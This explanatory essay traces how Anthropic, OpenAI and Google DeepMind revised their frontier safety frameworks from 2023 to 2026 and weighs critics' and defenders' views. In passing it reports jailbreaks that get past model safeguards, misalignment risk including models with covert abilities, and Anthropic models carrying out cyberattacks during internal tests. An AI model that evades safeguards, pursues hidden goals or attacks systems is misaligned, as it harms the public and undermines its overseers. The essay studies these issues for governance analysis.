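# How Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI revised their frontier safety frameworks

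## What the three frameworks are and when each was revised

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and how it will act on the results. These risks are catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build. Other company policies cover everyday faults, such as wrong or biased answers. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework (PF) in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. By December 2026, Anthropic had revised its document eight times, Google DeepMind three times and OpenAI once. It is disputed whether the three companies' rules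 became more alike, became less alike or all loosened over that period.

### How a framework works

A company first describes a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to guide a person with little training through making a biological weapon. This description is called a capability threshold. The company then tests its models, often during training as well as before release, to see whether any have reached the threshold or are approaching it. It also specifies safeguards for the threshold. Some are security measures to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Others limit what users can get the model to do after release. Finally, the company specifies who judges the test results and who decides whether work on the model may continue.

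OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), illustrates its whole procedure with an invented case. The company's testing team discovers a much better way of prompting its models and uses it to project that a model due to finish training within six months will reach the most severe level of cybersecurity risk. The team reports the forecast and asks for an urgent review. An internal advisory group accepts the evidence, and the chief executive agrees. OpenAI then stops developing the model until it has safeguards that lower the remaining risk by one level, and it tightens security to prevent the model's theft. The board of directors could overrule the decision but does not. The team repeats its tests every month, and an outside auditor, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, confirms the result before training continues towards the dangerous level.

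### The if-then commitment

The central promise in that case is that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place. Anthropic (2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments" in its own policy. They allow people who disagree about when or whether dangerous capabilities will arrive to agree on what should happen if they do, and a company need not pay for heavy safeguards before it has a model that needs them. But if the capability threshold is vague, the company can argue that no model has reached it, and if the safeguard is vague, almost any measure will satisfy the promise.

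Each of the three companies made such a commitment in its first framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, this was in practice a promise to halt development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

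OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that reached "high" risk in any category until safeguards had reduced the risk to "medium". It also committed to stop developing any model that reached "critical" risk until safeguards had reduced the risk to "high".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) allowed two responses if a model passed the warning tests before the right safeguards were ready. The company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or it would "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Either response had to ensure that no model reached a dangerous level without appropriate security, and that no such model went to users without appropriate limits on its use. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, required a stop if safeguards were missing.

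### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

All three companies organized their frameworks into numbered or named levels, but the levels stood for different things. Anthropic's 2023 policy described levels of capability and, for each, a set of safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, as GovAI explains. A more capable model moved to a higher level, and Anthropic then had to apply all of that level's safeguards. The company worked out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely for later.

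Anthropic gave an idea of what one of these sets involves in October 2024, when it published non-binding plans for ASL-3. On the deployment side, Anthropic (2026) lists four layers:

- controls on who gets access to a model and in what form;
- classifiers, which are smaller AI models that check users' requests and the model's answers as they appear;
- slower monitoring of conversations after the fact;
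- a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get around a model's safeguards.

Anthropic planned to replace employees' standing high-level access to the weights with temporary access that required approval. It also planned to set out decoy copies of the weights to expose intruders.

The 2023 policy also required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months and to design the evaluations with a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to ensure that a warning came well before a model developed a dangerous capability. To test whether a model could act on its own, Anthropic used tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. It also committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and updating the policy regularly.

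### OpenAI's risk scorecard

OpenAI graded a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy. For CBRN, for example, a model scored low if it was about as useful to a weapon-maker as a textbook or a search engine, and medium if it gave real help to people who were already experts in making a known threat. It scored high if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, to make a known one. Critical meant, among other things, that anyone at all could make a known threat with the model's help, or that the model, once connected to laboratory equipment, could do all the work of making one without a human.

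Each model received two scores per category, one before safeguards and one after. The testers ran the same evaluations both times, on different versions of the model. For the score before safeguards, OpenAI undertook to look for the worst case it knew of, which included fine-tuning a model (training it further) for the very misuse under test. Three rules followed from the scores:

- A score of high or above before safeguards obliged OpenAI to harden its security against theft of the model.
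- Only a model that scored medium or below after safeguards could be deployed.
- Only a model that scored high or below after safeguards could be developed further.

The rules applied to each category separately, so a high score in persuasion alone was enough to hold up a release. OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted users might count as a safeguard that lowers the score, and that a halt to development should not stop work that makes a model safer. The rules also allowed OpenAI to release a very dangerous model as long as the second score was low enough. They therefore depended heavily on how well the company could measure the risk that remained after safeguards, and OpenAI described its estimates of the levels as speculative.

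At the start, OpenAI spelled out its decision process more fully than the other two companies did. A Preparedness team ran the tests and reported every month. A Safety Advisory Group of people from across the company weighed the evidence and recommended action, treating a pause as a last resort. The chief executive, or someone they chose, then decided, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI's leadership could also decide without the advisory group, so the group had no veto.

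### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's levels, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), graded a model's capabilities. To set a CCL, the company identified the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm in a field, then asked what minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. The first framework contained seven CCLs in four fields. One covered autonomy, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented computers. Two covered biological weapons, one for help to amateurs with known agents and the other for help to experts with novel ones. Two covered cyberattacks, and two covered machine learning research. The lower research level was the ability to speed up AI progress substantially, for example by making algorithms improve three times as fast, and the higher one was the ability to fully automate AI research at a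 fraction of the cost of human labour.

To detect when a model was approaching a CCL, Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations", tests that a model would pass some way before reaching the CCL. If a model passed, the company would draw up a response plan.

The design's most distinctive feature was that it separated safeguards into two scales, one for security and one for deployment. Security measures ran from level 0, ordinary industry practice, to level 4, at which humans generally have no access to the weights. Deployment measures ran from level 0, ordinary safety training and filters, to level 3, at which the company could be highly confident that nobody could use the dangerous capability. Security needs separate attention because someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. With two scales, the company could in principle match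 a capability with strong security and lighter limits on use, or the reverse, whereas an ASL bundled the measures together.

In 2024, however, Google DeepMind had not yet decided which levels of security and deployment safeguards each CCL required, and said that it would develop plans to do so. It described the highest deployment level as an open research problem. It also named no officer or committee to make the decisions, and it called the whole framework exploratory. Google DeepMind's commitments were therefore about as concrete as OpenAI's on what would trigger action, but much less concrete on what action would follow.

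These differences make the companies' levels hard to compare. Anthropic's ASL-3 is a set of safeguards, OpenAI's "high" is a grade of risk, and a Google DeepMind CCL is a description of an ability, so a model that reaches one has not necessarily reached the others. The planned testing schedules also differed. OpenAI promised new tests whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency) more than doubled, while Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

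### Voluntary documents, open to revision

No law required any of the three companies to write its first framework. OpenAI presented the PF partly as a way to keep voluntary safety promises it had made in July 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still calls the RSP "our voluntary framework", although lawmakers in California and the European Union have since made some rules of this kind compulsory. At the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publicly agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks. Google DeepMind published the FSF that same month, and four more companies joined the agreement later.

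By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. It found that nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. Six frameworks contained all nine elements that METR looked for: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates.

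METR found that all twelve documents included a plan for updates. The three companies had said from the beginning that they would revise their rules. OpenAI called the PF "a living document" on its first page, and Google DeepMind expected the FSF "to evolve substantially". Under OpenAI's amendment procedure, any proposed change went to the Safety Advisory Group with the evidence for and against it, then to the chief executive, and the board could step in. So rewriting a framework does not by itself count against a company. But a company that writes, interprets and amends its own rules can also relax one when it becomes inconvenient, and outsiders can tell whether it has done so only by comparing the texts.

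### The versions and their dates

The table lists every version of the three frameworks in date order. The dates come from the changelog in the RSP, the version list on Google DeepMind's website, and the title pages of OpenAI's two texts, the second of which is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Date | Company and framework | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, RSP | 1.0 |
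| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, PF | Beta |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, FSF | 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, RSP | 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind, FSF | 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic, RSP | 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, PF | 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, RSP | 2.2 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, FSF | 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, RSP | 3.0 |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic, RSP | 3.1 |
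| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, FSF | 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic, RSP | 3.2 |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic, RSP | 3.3 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic, RSP | 3.4 |

The newest versions in early December 2026 were RSP 3.4, FSF 3.1 and PF version 2. OpenAI was rewriting the PF in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but had not published a third version by early December.

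The dates mark different kinds of events. Anthropic dates each version by the day it took effect. Google DeepMind published FSF 1.0 in May 2024 but aimed to implement it by early 2025, about when version 2.0 replaced it. Each company also chooses its own version numbers, so a new whole number may reflect a different amount of rewriting at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind.

The table also leaves out companion documents. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for its safety work, and logs changes to those goals separately from versions of the RSP (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. It is not a new version of the PF, which OpenAI (2026) says "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

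## The case that the three companies loosened together

Critics read this run of revisions as a retreat. On their account, the companies wrote strict rules while dangerous capabilities were far off, then relaxed them as those capabilities came near, each pointing at its rivals. The argument comes in pieces from several people, most of whom wrote about one company and some of whom accept only part of it. Put together, it has five steps:

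1. A framework is worth something only if it binds when keeping to it is costly.
2. Each company revised its framework before the costly terms fell due, or just as they did.
3. Each revision replaced fixed rules with the company's own judgment.
4. Each company cited its rivals as a reason.
5. Voluntary rules therefore give way together under competition.

### Promises and their cost

A company gives up nothing when it promises to stop at a danger that is years away. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company may lose its place among the leading developers if it keeps the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, made this point to Anthropic's staff after RSP 3.0 came out in February 2026. He argued that the purpose of commitments is that others can rely on them in bad conditions, "not just when they're easy to make".

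The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that remark among many others in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), and treats the new version as a matter of trust. He argues that, with no law behind the policy, the enforcement mechanism was public anger, which would damage the reputation of a company that broke its word. He complains that Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who pressed for the change, treats that anger as one more reason to avoid hard commitments.

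Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, makes the broadest historical claim. As far as he can recall, whenever an AI company has promised to do something safe and expensive later, it has "renege[d] as soon as the bill comes due". He allows one exception, for Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google with the promise of an ethics board. Yudkowsky tells readers to count only outcomes, not untested promises. By that rule, a framework cannot count in a company's favour while no model has reached its thresholds.

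### Revising before the bill arrives

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, right before it released o3, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The new version no longer covered persuasion. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quote Miranda Bogen, director of the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warned of "a troubling trend" if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems came close to posing it.

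In Anthropic's case, the critics can cite an account from the company's own side. When version 3.0 came out, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next severe thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the matching security standard in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so heavily that the effect would be similar. He concluded that the requirement was unreasonable. To a critic, the same facts show that the old promise was about to hold the company back, as its readers had expected.

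Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, says that many staff could see early discussion of a policy like version 3.0 by January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic published it. Meanwhile, outsiders kept relying on the old terms. But the long preparation makes it less likely that Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it could release one particular model. Timing is weak evidence in any case, because companies that release models every few months will nearly always revise their rules shortly before some release.

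### From fixed rules to judgment

OpenAI's 2025 version replaced the first framework's fixed limits on release and training with safeguards for each kind of risk, a change that Mowshowitz calls "a rather large retreat on the commitments". He also says it is not a functional change, since both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model once safeguards had brought the risk down. He objects that OpenAI grades its own safeguards and has not bound itself to resist future pressure to release.

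According to Goldman and Kahn, several other experts praised the 2025 text for its clearer risk categories and its attention to new threats such as models that copy themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, but said in the same comments that he was happy overall to see an update.

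Mowshowitz is harsher on Anthropic. He writes that under RSP 3.0 the company will make arguments that seem reasonable to itself and decide whether the benefits exceed the risks, and that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". Outsiders then have to decide whether they trust Anthropic's leaders to choose well. He suspects that the company was already deciding in this looser way when it released Claude Opus 4.6. But he does not think it should have kept a rule that would force a senseless pause, and he thanks it for admitting the change in advance.

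Under the older policy, crossing a threshold could halt development. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, feared a "frog-boiling" effect without such binary thresholds, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. Even a company acting in good faith, carefully comparing each new model with a slightly weaker one already in use, could gradually pass a point that it would have refused to cross in one step. Painter only partly agreed with the critics, however. He welcomed the new policy's emphasis on public risk reports and safety roadmaps, and took the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

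### Rivals as the reason

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the February 2026 change by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

That provision drew the strongest reactions to OpenAI's rewrite. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused the companies of openly racing to build uncontrollable AI while admitting the risks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions and that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone".

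These remarks imply that one company's retreat makes it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's reasoning to weaken other companies' willingness to make sacrifices for safety and to embolden people who want to press ahead regardless. He also accepts Anthropic's claim that its first policy helped prompt OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt theirs. If so, Anthropic's example could presumably also lead them to loosen those policies.

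The case is weakest for Google DeepMind. These critics draw their evidence from Anthropic's and OpenAI's texts and include Google DeepMind through generalizations, such as the journalist Garrison Lovely's remark that AI companies "are more alike than different". Unlike the other two companies' first frameworks, Google DeepMind's never strictly required a halt, so an argument that the company loosened its framework would have to rest on other parts of the text.

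### Was Anthropic's first promise unconditional?

Much of the anger at Anthropic concerns what it promised in 2023. In an early exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, replied that the critic could not have read the policy. He quoted its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if Anthropic's ability to build larger models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Hubinger also saw a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause. Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the online AI safety community, opened a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was roughly zero.

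Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company in advance so that it could not give in to temptation later. Some told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect itself from state-backed hackers. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the company benefited from this impression. He says Anthropic and its staff used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation.

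The defenders give three replies. Hubinger says he was describing the limits in the policy and never claimed that Anthropic could not change them. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies, says the idea included escape clauses from the start, in case careful developers slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, though he wishes the first RSP had not so strongly implied a unilateral commitment. Thomas points out that no version explained what a "commitment" meant in a document that Anthropic expected to amend.

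The defenders have some support in the RSP's text, which said even before the 2026 rewrite that Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. But Mowshowitz reads that provision as an emergency measure. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and invest in making the case to the US government for regulation. He argues that under version 3.0, Anthropic is willing to cross the thresholds first. Habryka replies to Karnofsky that if the promise had depended on other companies, the policy could have said so plainly. He thinks a promise that a company can drop whenever its leaders think a pause unwise does not commit it to anything.

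Even so, Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but he wants the company to answer for making the promise and then breaking it. The two sides agree that the policy described a pause and that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise it. They disagree about whether readers should have expected a revision to remove the pause itself. Thomas, who defends the new version, concedes that much of the first RSP's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He calls this "pretty poor judgement" and includes himself among those at fault. The charge of a broken promise is therefore fair to the extent that Anthropic's staff presented a revisable policy to outsiders as firm.

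### The dispute in late 2026

The dispute reached a wider public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The statement doesn't name the pledges, but The Next Web reported that the organizers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic announced and explained that decision, so "quietly" is a poor description of it.

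The statement is also limited as evidence about all three companies. Its preamble says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company. Tegmark and Marcus signed it, but so did Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. A signature therefore does not show that the signer wanted stricter frameworks. In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company has sought "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful.

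Some events of 2026 fit that picture better than the critics' view. In August OpenAI added safety practices after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging. Fortune (2026) reported that by September they appeared to be competing to look more attuned to safety, though neither wanted to slow down enough to lose customers. By then, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier AI if necessary. That request, however, supports the critics' view that companies cannot easily hold back alone.

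On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose about 7 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart, but he considered a general halt "infeasible and undesirable" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

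In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The six-week delay is a modest test of that pledge, and the rise in the share price suggests that investors did not see it as a heavy loss. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing at a near-term cost. The delay is evidence against the claim that competition rules out any costly restraint. It is weaker evidence on whether written rules constrain companies, because Amodei presented it as a proactive choice.

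### What must be true for the argument to hold

The critics' conclusion covers all three companies and names a cause, so it needs more than examples of weakened promises. It holds only if:

- the earlier frameworks would have forced a halt or another serious cost, with no exception wide enough to avoid it;
- the revisions took away more obligation than they added, at Google DeepMind as well as at Anthropic and OpenAI;
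- the companies revised because their models were nearing the thresholds, and not mainly because of new laws, routine reviews or flaws in the old rules;
- the companies' judgment led to laxer decisions than the fixed rules would have;
- competition actually drove the changes, and was not just the reason that the companies gave;
- the three companies moved in the same direction and responded to one another.

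## The case that the revisions corrected what had not worked

The companies say they wrote their first frameworks for dangers that did not yet exist, so they had to guess which tests would work, which safeguards they could build and how governments would respond. They say some of those guesses were wrong. On this view, keeping a faulty rule for the sake of consistency makes nobody safer, and critics should compare each new rule with how the old one worked in practice rather than with its wording.

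### Anthropic's first year under its own rules

When it replaced its first policy with RSP 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic listed the places where it had fallen short of the old text:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that it considered better, without updating the policy first.
- Some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers.
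- In one field, it had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold buffer, because it had no reliable way to predict how much warning a test would give.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded from them that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better way to track its compliance.

Anthropic's RSP changelog explains how the company applied the first lesson. Anthropic doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how a model's abilities might grow. It also stopped relying on tests that the board had approved in advance, because the best tests changed too often. Instead, it had to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold.

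Some of these changes are easier to defend than others. Making the case that a model is safe is arguably more demanding than running a fixed list of tests, which can miss a danger nobody foresaw. The gaps Anthropic found in its testing partly support the longer interval, though a three-day delay alone would hardly justify adding three months. Anthropic removed the buffer requirement because it could not meet it.

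### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026

In explaining RSP 3.0, Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025, with a burden it considers reasonable. But it argues that the same approach would not work for more dangerous models.

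Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. Passing them, however, does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. AI research ability was also hard to assess. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that such judgments were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

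When it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. But it had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and an uncertain result was weak evidence for asking them to. Governments had in any case moved more slowly than it expected.

Anthropic also doubted that it could build the highest safeguards alone. It cites a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research organization. RAND's top security level, SL5, would stop the most capable state hackers even in their highest-priority operations, but RAND calls it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its unfinished upper levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

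The RSP also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so this part of its case is a forecast, unlike its trouble with ambiguous tests, which had already happened.

### Karnofsky's case for public goals

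Karnofsky, who led the work on RSP 3.0, defends it by arguing that a safety target changes a company's behaviour when it is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks was such a target. To reach it, staff had to build classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them running cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and get partners who sold access to the models to run the same checks. Many of these staff had other priorities, and Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the RSP. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

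He thinks the ASL-3 security standard had mixed results. Anthropic built up its security teams, which he thinks was good, but it also put much of its effort into a few measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He thinks the higher standards did harm. They were out of reach and so of little use for planning, and they gave the company a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding would have triggered huge costs or a pause. GovAI reports that Anthropic cited the same perverse incentive as one of its reasons for the rewrite.

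Karnofsky concludes that companies should publish demanding goals and grade themselves openly. He argues that a company can rarely write a promise years ahead that will still be right when it falls due, and that a bad promise can force the company into the wrong action or discredit the whole policy. He accepts that a company with this much freedom may do nothing, and that the approach depends on employees who take it seriously. He calls it an open question whether the new goals will motivate work as strongly as the threat of a delay did.

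His best example doesn't settle that question either. The jailbreak work succeeded under the old policy, when missing the standard could delay a release. It is good evidence that an achievable target can get a company to act, but it doesn't show that the target would have worked without that consequence.

### What replaced the fixed commitments

In RSP 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Under the current version, if a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more of the model's uses and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting the threat. It recommends that the industry go further, so that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or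 misuse stolen weights. Meeting that standard would probably require security at RAND's fourth level, SL4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard unilaterally.

Anthropic now sets out its own goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It may change them, but has committed to avoid lowering a goal simply because it cannot reach it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met one goal almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system for finding jailbreaks that matched or exceeded the combined findings of the outsiders paid through its bug bounties. That month it also set a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

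The jailbreak goal is the best evidence so far for Karnofsky's view, because Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting the goal when it announced it. But Anthropic itself chose the goal, made the comparison and declared the result.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. It must explain how its models' abilities, the possible threats and its safeguards relate to one another, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described last time. If its decision to proceed depends heavily on the dangers that rivals' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

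Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) illustrates the method in its discussion of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic bases its argument on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and then lists ways the reasoning could be wrong.

In August, Anthropic also admitted that it had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and it downgraded one of its own verdicts from February. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) adds that Anthropic raised one risk level from "very low" to "low", citing incidents that included cyberattacks by three of its models during internal tests. These disclosures support Karnofsky's claim that a company can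 be more candid when a bad finding does not automatically stop its work. But readers learned of the eleven-month gap in the classifiers only from a report published afterwards.

The rules on outside review are narrower. Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky concedes that the requirement should ideally apply earlier. He attributes the late trigger partly to a lack of time to refine it and partly to such reviews being experimental.

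Anthropic nevertheless gave METR extensive access to review part of the August report before it had declared that threshold crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had. An outside body could therefore publicly question one of the company's central judgments.

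Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic had by then reworded the threshold twice since February, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revised policy still has the ambiguity that Anthropic criticized in the old one.

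### GovAI's assessment of the exchange

GovAI started with a rather negative view of RSP 3.0 but became more positive after studying it. In its view, Anthropic had three options. The company could have kept its promise and paused, but fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the risk that its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer new measures in return, which GovAI prefers. Anthropic also left its existing safeguards in place, and no other frontier company gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

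GovAI also sees drawbacks. It thinks Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, although GovAI already doubted that the company would pause. Anthropic also no longer promises to make an affirmative case that it has dealt with the risks of a model able to do an entry-level researcher's work. Other companies may copy the looser terms without publishing similar reports.

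GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have made more commitments on its own, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability. The criticism is strong because neither measure depends on what rivals do or on security technology that does not yet exist.

### OpenAI's new categories and safeguards test

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the changes to the company's own testing, expert advice and experience, but does not list failures as Anthropic did. OpenAI wanted to focus more sharply on the most serious risks and set clearer rules for safeguards. It now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (a danger that did not exist before), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI applied these criteria and moved persuasion to its other policies.

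OpenAI replaced its four grades of risk with two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model with Critical capability must also have them during development. The Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before making a recommendation. OpenAI also added automated tests, because it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

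AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, makes the best argument for OpenAI's rewrite. Its *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identifies a basic flaw in how the old framework scored models after safeguards were added. A protected model will usually refuse a direct request for help with a weapon, so it looks safe when the capability tests are repeated, but a determined user may get past the refusal with a jailbreak. The score could therefore fall to "medium" while the model remained dangerous. The new framework calls for evidence that safeguards are robust. It also addresses harm by misaligned models used inside OpenAI, which the old one barely covered.

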